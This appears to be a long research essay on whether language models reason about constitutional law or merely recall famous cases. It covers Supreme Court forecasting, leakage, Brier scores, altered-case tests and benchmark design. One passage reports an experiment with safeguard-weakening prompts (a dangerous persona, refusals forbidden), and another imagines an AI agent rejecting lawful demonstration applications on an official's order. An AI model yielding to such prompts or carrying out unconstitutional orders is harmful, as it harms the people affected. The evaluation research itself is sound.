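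Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions. The problem was worst in politically salient cases that the Court later resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. An informal test of an earlier term had a similar result. In Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, an author describes giving a popular AI model the briefs from each case of the 2024–25 term. The model predicted unanimous rulings in 21 percent of cases, but 42 percent were unanimous. One possible explanation is that public writing about a prominent dispute focuses on the political conflict, while the ruling may depend on a procedural point that few commentators discussed.

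### Whether the outcomes were really hidden

The models' training data ended before the Court decided the cases. The term opened on 6 October 2025, and the Court issued its last opinions in argued cases on 30 June 2026, according to Lat, in *Supreme Court Term In Review*. The last of the four models to be released, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, before the term opened. Engel and colleagues give January 2025 as the end of its training data, while Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, estimate July 2025, but both dates precede every ruling.

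A model with web access could still have looked up rulings that the Court had already issued, and even before a ruling it could have read other people's forecasts. The errors that Stillwell and Harrington describe are evidence against widespread leakage, because a model that had looked up the answers would not keep predicting ideological splits that never happened. The safest design is to record the forecasts before the Court rules. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* did this by inviting people to compete against *The Economist*'s AI forecasts on several pending cases. However, a contest about a few consequential cases can't show whether models do better or worse on obscure ones.

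A single term is also a small sample. Legalytics, a newsletter of Supreme Court statistics, counts 56 signed decisions in cases argued that term, with 495 individual votes. Votes within a case are closely related, so they provide much less evidence than 495 separate tests would. For a model that names the winner in 75 percent of 56 cases, the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Splitting the cases into constitutional and other disputes, or into prominent and obscure ones, would widen the margin for each group.

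### What counts as a good forecast

A forecaster can predict case outcomes fairly well without reading any law. Katz and colleagues built a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs include the justice, the type of party, the issue, the court below and each justice's past tendency to reverse or dissent. For each term, they trained it only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of justices' votes from 1816 to 2015. Over the last century of that period, it did nearly 5 percent better than a simple guessing rule tuned with hindsight.

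The table compares the statistical model with two fixed guesses and with players of FantasySCOTUS, a prediction league that Josh Blackman, one of the model's creators, launched in 2009. Both guesses use the counts of affirmances and reversals in the statistical model's data.

| Forecaster | Period | Cases correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' statistical model | 1816–2015 | 70.2 |
| Always "affirm" | 1816–2015 | 59.7 |
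| Always "reverse" | 1816–2015 | 40.3 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2023–24 term | 83.1 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024–25 term | 76.4 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2025–26 term | 94.7 |

Always guessing "reverse" works poorly over two centuries of cases but much better on recent ones, because the modern Court has reversed in roughly two-thirds of the cases it hears. The guess would now be right almost as often as the statistical model was over its whole period, so a language model's score of 70 percent on recent cases would be weak evidence of legal skill.

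The league's results vary too much from year to year to provide a single benchmark. The first two crowd figures come from *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, and the third comes from Nielson's *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court*. The crowd's accuracy rose by 18 points in one year, probably because the second set of cases was easier. Blackman, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2026, thinks recent appointments have made the Court more predictable because fewer votes are in doubt.

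A language model that correctly predicted 80 percent of the winners in the 2025–26 term would score ten percentage points above the historical statistical model but fifteen below the crowd. The crowd may have had more information, since Nielson notes that the rulings were especially predictable after oral argument. A fair comparison would use the same cases and make every forecast at the same stage, before or after argument.

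### Prominent events before and after the cutoff

The clearest comparison of prominent and obscure events before and after a cutoff uses questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market where people bet on future events. Li and colleagues asked six models for the probability of "yes" on 3,000 of its yes-or-no questions. The prompt contained only the question, and the models had no search tool.

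The study scores forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The four Claude models averaged between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only slightly better.

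Li and colleagues measured prominence by the amount of money traded and divided the questions into thirds. The table shows the Brier score for the most heavily traded third minus the score for the least traded third. A negative number means the model did better on prominent events.

| Model | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.026 | +0.019 |
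| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.005 | +0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.014 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.018 | +0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.022 | 0.000 |

For five of the six models, prominent events were easier than obscure ones in the earlier period and harder in the later one. Li and colleagues attribute this to models being able to recall the outcomes of prominent events from before the cutoff but having to forecast later ones. They suggest that seven billion parameters may be too few to memorise even prominent events.

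The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the pattern suggests. The study gives no margins of error for these gaps, but its margins for each period as a whole suggest that chance could move a single gap by about 0.025 in either direction. Nearly all the gaps in the table are no larger than that. The Claude models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

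The dates also make recall a weaker explanation. According to the study, Qwen's training data end in October 2023 and both groups of questions fall after that date. If so, Qwen2.5 32B could not have recalled the earlier outcomes, and something else must explain its reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a listed training cutoff of January 2026, and about 42 percent of the questions in the later group had resolved by then. The Claude models also scored slightly worse overall on the earlier questions, which is hard to explain if they remembered many of the outcomes.

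If the same reversal occurred in law, models would do best on famous decided cases and worst on prominent undecided ones. A high score on Brown and Miranda would then be a poor guide to how a model would handle the next major dispute over segregation or confessions. Stillwell and Harrington found that models overpredicted division in politically salient cases, which is consistent with this pattern.

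The comparison with court cases is only an analogy, because trading volume measures attention before an outcome, while a case becomes a landmark mostly through what courts and scholars write afterwards. Heavy trading may also be a sign that an event is hard to predict, whereas a prominent court case can be easy to predict if the precedents are clear. Judges also have to give legal reasons for their decisions, while football results and cryptocurrency prices need no such justification. Sports and cryptocurrency supplied far more of the later questions than politics, which supplied only 64 of about 1,500.

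### Older and newer decisions in European courts

In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) makes a similar before-and-after comparison with real court decisions. Nine models received decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, and performed tasks such as identifying the type of court or the subject of the case. The comparison covers 4,908 decisions dated up to 2023 and 1,099 from 2025 onwards, matched by task and correct answer.

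Every model was less accurate on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. If memorisation were the cause, the drop should be largest in models that could have seen only the older decisions. The two models whose published cutoffs precede all the newer decisions, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, but Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models tested, lost the most. Ovcharov therefore found no sign of memorisation and suspects that the newer decisions differ slightly from the older ones.

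This result provides little evidence about recall of famous rulings, because the models were given the text of each decision and seldom needed to remember anything. A keyword search got 96 percent on one Dutch task because the decisions usually contained the answer. The Czech decisions come from the country's Constitutional Court, but the informative Czech task was only to tell a judgment on the merits from a procedural ruling. In the only forecasting task, models were given the facts of French cases and had to predict the outcome. The best model was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for always choosing the most common outcome. The comparison isn't broken down by how well known the decisions were.

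Engel and colleagues come closer to a constitutional test by asking seven models whether a government had violated the right to freedom of assembly in 13 cases before the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, the models received a summary of the facts that the court's staff had prepared before the ruling. This is a strength because the facts in a published judgment may be arranged to support the result.

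Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, had training cutoffs before all 13 rulings and were right 64 and 77 percent of the time. The newer models, whose training data might have included some of the rulings, ranged from 38 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's perfect score could be due to memory or to skill. With only 13 cases, each one changes a model's score by almost 8 percentage points, so the study can't show how much memory contributed.

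In one version of the test, both older models' scores rose to 100 percent when they were given passages from the court's own guide to its case law. The passages may have helped the models apply the court's principles. But the guide dates from 2025, and if it already discussed any of the 13 rulings, the passages could have revealed the answers.

### An invented car accident

Invented facts let researchers set the right answer in advance. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a made-up lawsuit over a car accident. The court was in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied.

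Suppose two Nebraskans collide in Kansas. Wyoming follows an old rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, so its courts should apply Kansas law. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here is Nebraska, where both parties live. The correct answer changes if the lawsuit moves from one court to the other, or if Kansas and Nebraska are swapped. The experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which should make no difference.

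Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions of the judges they studied, and no evidence that sympathy did. Their *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023) reports that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's modern standard tended to follow the older rule instead.

The law professor Eric Posner and a colleague, Shivam Saran, later gave the problem to language models, including GPT-5. The models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. This is good evidence that the models matched the rule to the facts, because guessing or always naming the same state would be right only half the time.

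However, this evidence covers only one narrow problem. Klerman and Spamann's 2019 draft was public five years before GPT-5's training data ended, so that data may have included a description of the invented accident and the correct analysis. Replacing the four states with others that follow the same two approaches would show whether this affected the result.

The result fits an earlier experiment with a different problem. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal and varied both the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, while professional judges had done the opposite. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge failed.

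### Predicting judges, applying rules and settling open questions

In the South Dakota version of the accident, the correct answer depends on whether the model is being tested on applying the law or on predicting what judges will do. Under the law, the answer is the state where both parties live, but judges often choose the state where the accident happened. A model that gives the right answer for one task would then fail a test of the other.

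Constitutional hypotheticals raise the same difficulty. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) studied whether judges' feelings about the parties affect their rulings. In one problem, a city jail strip-searched every new inmate. According to an account in The Volokh Conspiracy, judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than a man arrested for a violent crime, although the ruling would cover all inmates. In another, judges were more willing to admit drug evidence under the Fourth Amendment when the police had found heroin rather than two marijuana cigarettes. Predicting judges' rulings well therefore requires taking account of details that a model applying the law should ignore.

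Famous precedents can also affect tests that use invented facts. In 2012, the Supreme Court upheld a jail search policy similar to the invented jail's in Florence v. Board of Chosen Freeholders. A model asked about the invented jail today could recall that ruling and repeat its result without working through the constitutional argument.

The wording of a question affects which task a model performs, though perhaps only partly. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals on invented disputes where a rule conflicted with fairness. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness. When asked instead to predict judges' decisions, they were somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than the people. A researcher who asks a model to "decide" a case and marks its answer against the court's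 ruling may therefore be measuring both legal analysis and forecasting.

A contested constitutional question has no agreed answer to grade a model against. In its 2025–26 term, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government conducted a search when it acquired a man's cellphone-location records, and Legalytics quotes one account that called the result "somewhat surprising". A model that predicted the opposite result would have been wrong about the outcome, but its legal argument might still have been good, since the precedents left enough room for three justices to dissent.

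Different models may also give different answers to such questions. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* raises this problem in contract law, where scholars have long debated whether a contract is a promise to perform or an option to pay damages instead. Rizner argues that choosing a language model has become an exercise of legal judgment. If two models disagreed, better recall would not settle which was right, and a majority vote among models would only show which view was more common in their training.

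A test of contested questions would have to grade the model's argument, preferably using experts who disagree about the result. They could check whether the model identifies the competing precedents, states them accurately and answers the strongest objection. Engel and colleagues graded the arguments in their 13 cases on eight such criteria, but the graders were language models drawn from the seven being tested. Higher grades were only weakly associated with more accurate predictions. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one would have the higher grade about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Either the graders were poor judges of legal argument, or a model can often reach the court's result with a bad argument and miss it with a good one.

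## What a correct answer about a famous case shows

Suppose that a model correctly states what the Supreme Court decided in ten famous constitutional cases. Those answers are evidence that it can reason about constitutional law only if a model that couldn't reason would have been less likely to give them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far they should move an evaluator:

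$$\frac{P(\text{reasons} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{recalls} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{reasons})}{P(\text{recalls})} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{reasons})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{recalls})}$$

"Reasons" means the model can both recall an answer and work one out from facts and rules. "Recalls" means it can only recall or guess. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the answers are not evidence for either possibility.

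### Ten correct answers

This table uses invented success rates to show how much the choice of cases matters.

| | Famous cases | Unfamiliar cases, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can reason | 97% right | 90% right |
| Recall-only model | 95% right | 55% right |
| Likelihood ratio, one correct answer | 1.02 | 1.64 |
| Likelihood ratio, ten correct answers | 1.2 | 138 |

An evaluator who began undecided would be 55 percent confident that the model can reason after ten correct answers on famous cases, and more than 99 percent confident (odds of 138 to 1) after ten on unfamiliar ones. Reaching those odds with famous cases alone would take about 236 correct answers in a row. Even if the model can reason, it would achieve this less than once in a thousand attempts.

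Errors also affect the odds. Nine correct answers and one wrong one still favour reasoning by about 19 to 1 when the cases are unfamiliar, but slightly favour the recall-only model, by about 1.4 to 1, when they are famous.

These figures multiply the ratios for the separate answers, which is valid only if the answers are independent. Ten questions about police confessions may provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, and three correct answers on unfamiliar cases favour reasoning by only 4.4 to 1.

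The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a recall-only model would get 55 percent of the unfamiliar cases right. If it could get 80 percent right by some shortcut, ten correct answers would favour reasoning by only 3.2 to 1. Such shortcuts exist in European court decisions, where some words give away the answers. When Ovcharov hid those words, one model's accuracy at telling two kinds of Dutch document apart fell from 100 to 52 percent, about what guessing would get, although Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy barely fell. Ovcharov recommends reporting a baseline that uses no model, such as a keyword search, and a version of each task with the giveaway words hidden. Both help replace the assumed 55 percent with a measured figure.

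A model can also answer correctly without remembering the opinions or understanding the legal argument. Zhang and colleagues found that models answered some questions about overruled precedents by comparing dates, since an earlier case can't overrule a later one.

Finally, a model can sometimes recall even an obscure case. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to forecast the outcome of Joyce Hargress's little-known 2018 appeal over disability benefits. In one version of the test, all five claims behind the forecast described the court's actual decision, so the model was evidently recalling the case.

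### Names, facts and rules

A question that gives only a case's name tests memory, however famous or obscure the case is. Even an excellent lawyer who had never read Crain v. United States could not deduce from its name that the Court threw out a conviction because the record showed no plea. The two models in the example would be equally likely to get such a question wrong if they had the same memory, so the likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is close to 1.

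LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests for language models, separates "rule-recall" from "rule-conclusion" questions, according to Corbo. A rule-recall question might ask for the rule on hearsay in American federal courts, while a rule-conclusion question states the rule and the facts and asks for the outcome. Only rule-conclusion questions can show much about reasoning, and a score averaged over both kinds hides the difference between recall and reasoning.

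Supplying the facts also removes part of a lawyer's work. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) point out that the legal benchmarks they know of use facts that experts have already organized and stripped of irrelevant details. They argue that such tests measure the best a model can do, not how it would do with a confused account from someone without a lawyer. Their own experiment, which added typing errors and irrelevant details to 100 exam questions, generally lowered the scores of three small OpenAI models. The experiment is too small to show how large the effect is, but a model that passes such a benchmark may still miss the decisive fact in a disorganized account.

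Some kinds of legal reasoning are much harder for models than others, even when the relevant facts are already laid out. Zhang and Gray (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, represented cases as lists of legally relevant facts and asked models to compare them. The models were good at finding differences between two cases. They scored 65 to 92 percent on working out how a difference could support an argument, but only 11 to 34 percent on deciding which differences were significant. Models newer than those tested in 2025 may do better, but the gap shows that an evaluation needs to be more specific than whether a model "can reason".

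### Brandenburg in four versions

A single landmark case, such as Brandenburg v. Ohio, can provide several tests of a language model. In that 1969 decision, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a filmed rally about possible revenge against the government. The Court held that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if their speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

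This test replaced the "clear and present danger" test from Schenck v. United States, a 1919 case about leaflets against the draft. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) uses the two cases to argue that such phrases get their meaning from the facts of the decisions that apply them. A model that can recite "imminent lawless action" may therefore still fail to identify what counts as imminent.

The four versions are:

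1. Named: What did the Supreme Court hold in Brandenburg v. Ohio?
2. Disguised: An anarchist tells a dozen supporters in a warehouse that officials may one day have to pay for their crimes, and a student films the speech. The state convicts the speaker under a law against advocating political violence. Is the conviction constitutional?
3. Altered: The speaker stands with an armed crowd outside an official's house and tells them to break in and attack at once. They start towards the door. The state convicts the speaker under a law that punishes only incitement to immediate violence.
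4. New: A man livestreams to 50,000 strangers and urges them to smash a bank's windows the next time the power fails. A storm is due that night.

The conviction is unconstitutional in the disguised version of the case and should stand in the altered version. For it to stand, the altered version has to change the statute as well as the speech. The Court struck down Ohio's law because it punished mere advocacy, so a conviction under the same law could fail even if the speaker had started a riot. An evaluator who changed only the speech might therefore mark a correct answer wrong.

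The next table gives made-up success rates for each kind of question and adds an obscure case for comparison. The questions in the row for new disputes have clear answers, unlike the livestream example.

| Question | Reasoning model right | Recall-only model right | One right answer favours reasoning by | One wrong answer favours recall-only by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark, named | 97% | 95% | 1.02 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
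| Obscure case, named | 30% | 30% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Landmark, disguised | 92% | 80% | 1.15 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Landmark, altered | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| New dispute | 90% | 55% | 1.6 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

A question about an altered version of a landmark case is the most informative because a model that relies only on recall will get it wrong. If a model recalls Brandenburg well and still overturns the conviction in the altered version, it has probably repeated the famous result. When a model fails to give the outcome of an obscure case, that shows only that it doesn't recall the case.

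Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 well-known riddles in this way in *The Riddle Riddle*, removing the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models solved 85 percent of the originals but only 51 percent of the altered riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

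Fascendini and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning, which probably widened the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles, so the weakness varies considerably between models.

Other puzzles have given similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but often gave the memorised solutions to the altered versions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) changed the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors to win a car. In the changed version, the contestant wants one particular sheep and should stay, but several models still recommended switching.

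The results from Avena and colleagues are evidence that familiar wording can override a model's ability to reason about probability. Their conclusion that current models are not genuine probabilistic reasoners is too strong, because their best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on, solved 84 percent of the counterintuitive problems.

A model might also get an altered case wrong because it read carelessly or because the alteration made the question harder. Altering an obscure case in the same way provides a control. If the model answers correctly about the altered obscure case but repeats the famous outcome for an altered Brandenburg, careless reading is a poor explanation.

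### Objections

Knowing precedents is part of a lawyer's job. Someone who could reason well about free speech but had never heard of *Brandenburg* would write a bad brief. Professional exams therefore test both knowledge and the ability to apply it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on one such exam, for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. None passed, although their preliminary results had been fairly good.

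This is a good reason to test knowledge, but not to treat knowledge as proof of reasoning. Looking up a precedent helps a lawyer who has forgotten it, but not one who can't apply it. Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately would show which problem a model has. Landmark cases are also a poor sample of legal knowledge, since most disputes depend on less famous decisions, which models recall less reliably.

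Lawyers also know landmark cases best, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Their training can even mislead them in a similar way. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that legal training pulled people towards the standard contract term and away from the one in front of them. Models showed a related weakness on one question, where most chose the same wrong answer because of a prominent price elsewhere in the contract. For a very familiar type of agreement, the models were as accurate without any of the contract's language as with it.

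But confidence in lawyers' reasoning rests on the exams with invented facts that they have usually passed, and on the testing of their arguments by judges and opponents, rather than on their knowledge of landmark cases. It would be very unusual for a person to memorise thousands of holdings without learning to apply them, but a language model's training makes this a serious possibility. The same answer about Brandenburg can therefore justify more confidence in a lawyer than in a model, even if both know famous cases best.

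The 100 people who took part in the riddle experiment solved 51 percent of the original riddles and 81 percent of the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the originals. However, few of the participants reported knowing the riddles beforehand, and a model that has memorised Brandenburg should be compared with a lawyer who knows the case. The experiment therefore does not settle how human experts would compare with the models.

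A gap in accuracy between famous and obscure cases might have nothing to do with memory. Courts and textbooks have had decades to state Brandenburg's rule clearly, which could make it easier to apply. Other cases are famous because they are hard. A simple comparison of accuracy would therefore not separate the effect of fame from the effect of difficulty.

One remedy is to compare cases that apply the same rule. In Hess v. Indiana, a much less famous decision from 1973, the Court used the Brandenburg test to protect an antiwar demonstrator who had said that the crowd would take the street later. Another is to measure how much accuracy falls when the decisive facts change, and then subtract the fall for obscure cases from the fall for famous ones:

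$$\text{effect of fame} = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}})_{\text{famous}} - (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}})_{\text{obscure}}$$

Here *A* is accuracy when the question supplies the facts. If the alterations lower accuracy from 95 to 70 percent for famous cases and from 85 to 80 percent for obscure ones, the effect of fame is 25 − 5 = 20 points. Comparing the two drops cancels out the general difficulty of each group. The result could still mislead if the alterations to famous cases were harder, so the same lawyers should write both sets of alterations to the same instructions.

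Arvin and Demir also both found that models' scores barely fall when researchers replace the names of cases. But a model could keep its score by matching the passage with a similar-sounding holding rather than applying a rule, and it may recognise a famous case without the name. Avena and colleagues found that some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle even when it was disguised. Stronger models are also the most likely to reason well, so a disguised landmark case is least reliable as a test of reasoning for the models where the question matters most.

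The most serious difficulty is that recall and reasoning are not exclusive. A good answer about the livestream would recall the Brandenburg test and then apply it, and a real model may reason on some questions and merely recall on others. No evaluator has to choose between two pure types, though. Suppose that a model reasons on a share *m* of questions and relies on recall for the rest. With the success rates from the first example, its accuracy on unfamiliar cases is

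$$\text{accuracy} = 0.90m + 0.55(1-m)$$

A score of 76 out of 100 gives an *m* of 0.6, plus or minus about 0.24. On famous cases, raising *m* from 0 to 1 would raise accuracy only from 95 to 97 percent, and the margin of error for 100 questions is nearly 4 points. A test of famous cases would need more than 6,000 questions to estimate *m* as precisely, and there aren't that many famous cases.

### Whether a model would abide by a constitution

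Correct answers about landmark cases don't show that a model would respect constitutional limits in its work. A model can state a rule but fail to apply it to new facts, or apply it correctly in an exam but ignore it when carrying out a task. A developer or government might still be tempted to test a model this way because the answers are easy to mark.

Chinese civil law provides good evidence of the gap between stating and applying a rule. China's new Civil Code took effect in 2021, but the older statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events, such as a guarantee given in 2016. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of court cases and asked which provisions applied. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, counting both missing and unnecessary provisions as errors. Every model scored above 0.70 when the new law governed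 and below 0.25 when the old law did.

The models had the relevant legal knowledge. They correctly identified whether a provision came from the new code or an older statute 88 to 100 percent of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80 percent of general questions about when each law applies. A hint about the issue raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42, so part of the problem was that the model didn't use its knowledge without a hint. Similarly, a model might explain Brandenburg perfectly but fail to identify the issue in a request to punish a speaker.

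An existing test of constitutional compliance mostly measures knowledge. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote 203 questions about China's Constitution as part of a larger test of whether models' responses meet the country's content rules. Of these, 90 test knowledge of facts, 90 test comprehension of provisions and only 23 present a scenario, so each scenario answer changes the scenario score by more than 4 percentage points.

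Cui and colleagues also gave ten models the full text of the Constitution and checked whether their answers applied its principles to the situation. The table compares these results with the overall compliance rates for five of the models.

| Model | Compliance rate (%) | Applied constitutional principles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.3 | 93 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 86.4 | 30 |
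| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 39 |

DeepSeek 7B had a slightly better compliance rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but applied the principles less than a third as often. Across all ten models, the correlation between compliance and applying the principles was 0.69, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Cui and colleagues suggest that the Constitution may be a source of the norms behind compliance. A simpler explanation is that stronger models do better on both tests. A single language model graded how the principles were applied, which adds uncertainty.

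A model can be counted as compliant when it refuses to answer. In a separate experiment with prompts designed to weaken models' safeguards, average compliance with the original questions was 93 percent, but the models refused 85 percent of them, so much of their compliance consisted of refusals. When the prompts added a dangerous persona and forbade refusals, compliance fell from 89 to 61 percent for the non-Chinese models and from 97 to 91 percent for the Chinese ones. Changing a prompt cannot remove constitutional knowledge from a model, so something other than knowledge must have determined how the models responded.

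Even those prompts test only what a model writes. Suppose a city uses an AI agent to process applications for demonstrations, and an official tells it to reject every application from one group because its leader once praised political violence. The agent could reject the applications even if it can explain that Brandenburg protects such speech and would write, if prompted, that the rejections are unconstitutional. A model that would carry out the order is about as likely to state Brandenburg's holding correctly as one that would object, so a correct statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

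*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a reason to think that an agent might know a constitutional rule and still ignore it. The paper studied agents that moved through simple grid worlds described in text and estimated what they believed about their surroundings. Some failures seemed to come from how the agents acted on the information they had, rather than from missing information. Grid worlds are very different from government offices, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would ignore a constitutional rule it knows. To measure that, evaluators would have to give agents realistic tasks, including some with lawful orders that they should carry out, and record what they do.

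### Designing a better test

Outside law, too, tests are often only weakly linked to the ability they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers discussed whether the test measured what it claimed to. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

Correlations between test scores can help check for this problem. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with tests of other abilities. If altered landmarks and new disputes both measure constitutional reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on either should correlate less with scores on named landmarks. This needs checking because, in Huang and colleagues' results, three well-known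 tests of general reasoning correlated at 0.83 or more with each other but at less than 0.2 with scores on old-law cases.

A test of constitutional reasoning should sample cases from every level of prominence and report each level separately. Otherwise a high average may only mean that most of the questions concerned landmarks. The main difficulty is the number of questions needed. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, 100 questions give a margin of error of 8 percentage points, and 400 questions reduce it to 4. Testing 400 cases at each of five levels, with each case in named, disguised and altered versions, would take 6,000 questions, and there may not be 400 real landmarks for the top level. Lawyers would also have to read many obscure opinions in full, because nobody has summarised them.

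Abstentions need to be counted separately because how much harm they do depends on the use. Demir scores a system by multiplying its rate of wrong citations by a weight *k* and adding its rate of unnecessary referrals to a human, so a lower score is better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave wrong citations in 18.4 percent of questions and unnecessary referrals in 3.0 percent. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed reduced wrong citations to 9.4 percent but raised unnecessary referrals to 12.7 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, Gemini alone scores slightly better, at 21.4 against 22.1. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, the pair scores much better, at 59.7 against 95.0. Reporting both rates lets users choose their own weight, although Demir knows of no estimate of the right one for legal research.

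A model should get credit for matched versions only when it gets both right. *PROSE* shows the risk of scoring them separately, using 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases in which one case supports the charge and the other doesn't. When a simulated defence lawyer challenged the accusations, one small model became more reluctant to convict but no better at telling the cases apart. It accepted only 8 percent of the unsupported charges, but it also rejected 56 percent of the supported ones.

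Writing the pairs takes a lot of work. Kordjamshidi and colleagues avoided most of this work in tax law by changing only numbers and letting a program recalculate the tax. No program can determine whether a speech incites imminent violence, so a lawyer would have to check every altered constitutional case. Developers could also train on the pairs once they are public. In *PROSE*, two small models trained on such pairs scored about 99 percent on new pairs of the same kind, but they accepted 94 to 97 percent of the unsupported charges in cases built differently. Evaluators should therefore keep some pairs secret and build some by another method.

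Cases decided after the training cutoff are useful because developers seldom publish their training data. *Test of Time* (2025) describes before-and-after comparisons and altered questions as two common substitutes for inspecting that data. But recent cases are scarce. Raina and colleagues collected 30 from the European Court of Human Rights, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a model that is right 80 percent of the time. The cases also become less useful as developers train new models on them, and they are still too recent to sort by prominence using citation counts.

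New hypotheticals avoid these limits, but experts may disagree about the answers. Three legal experts who judged 249 of the responses in Cui and colleagues' test had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the questions were yes-or-no and both answers were equally common, that score would mean all three agreed about 71 percent of the time. Lawyers might well agree less often about contested constitutional questions such as the one about the livestream.

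Dropping the disputed questions would simplify marking but leave mostly easy questions. Evaluators could instead keep the disputed ones, record how the experts divided and ask the model to state its confidence. If three constitutional lawyers split two to one over the livestream and the model reports 99 percent confidence in its answer, it has failed to reflect that the law is unsettled, whichever side it takes.
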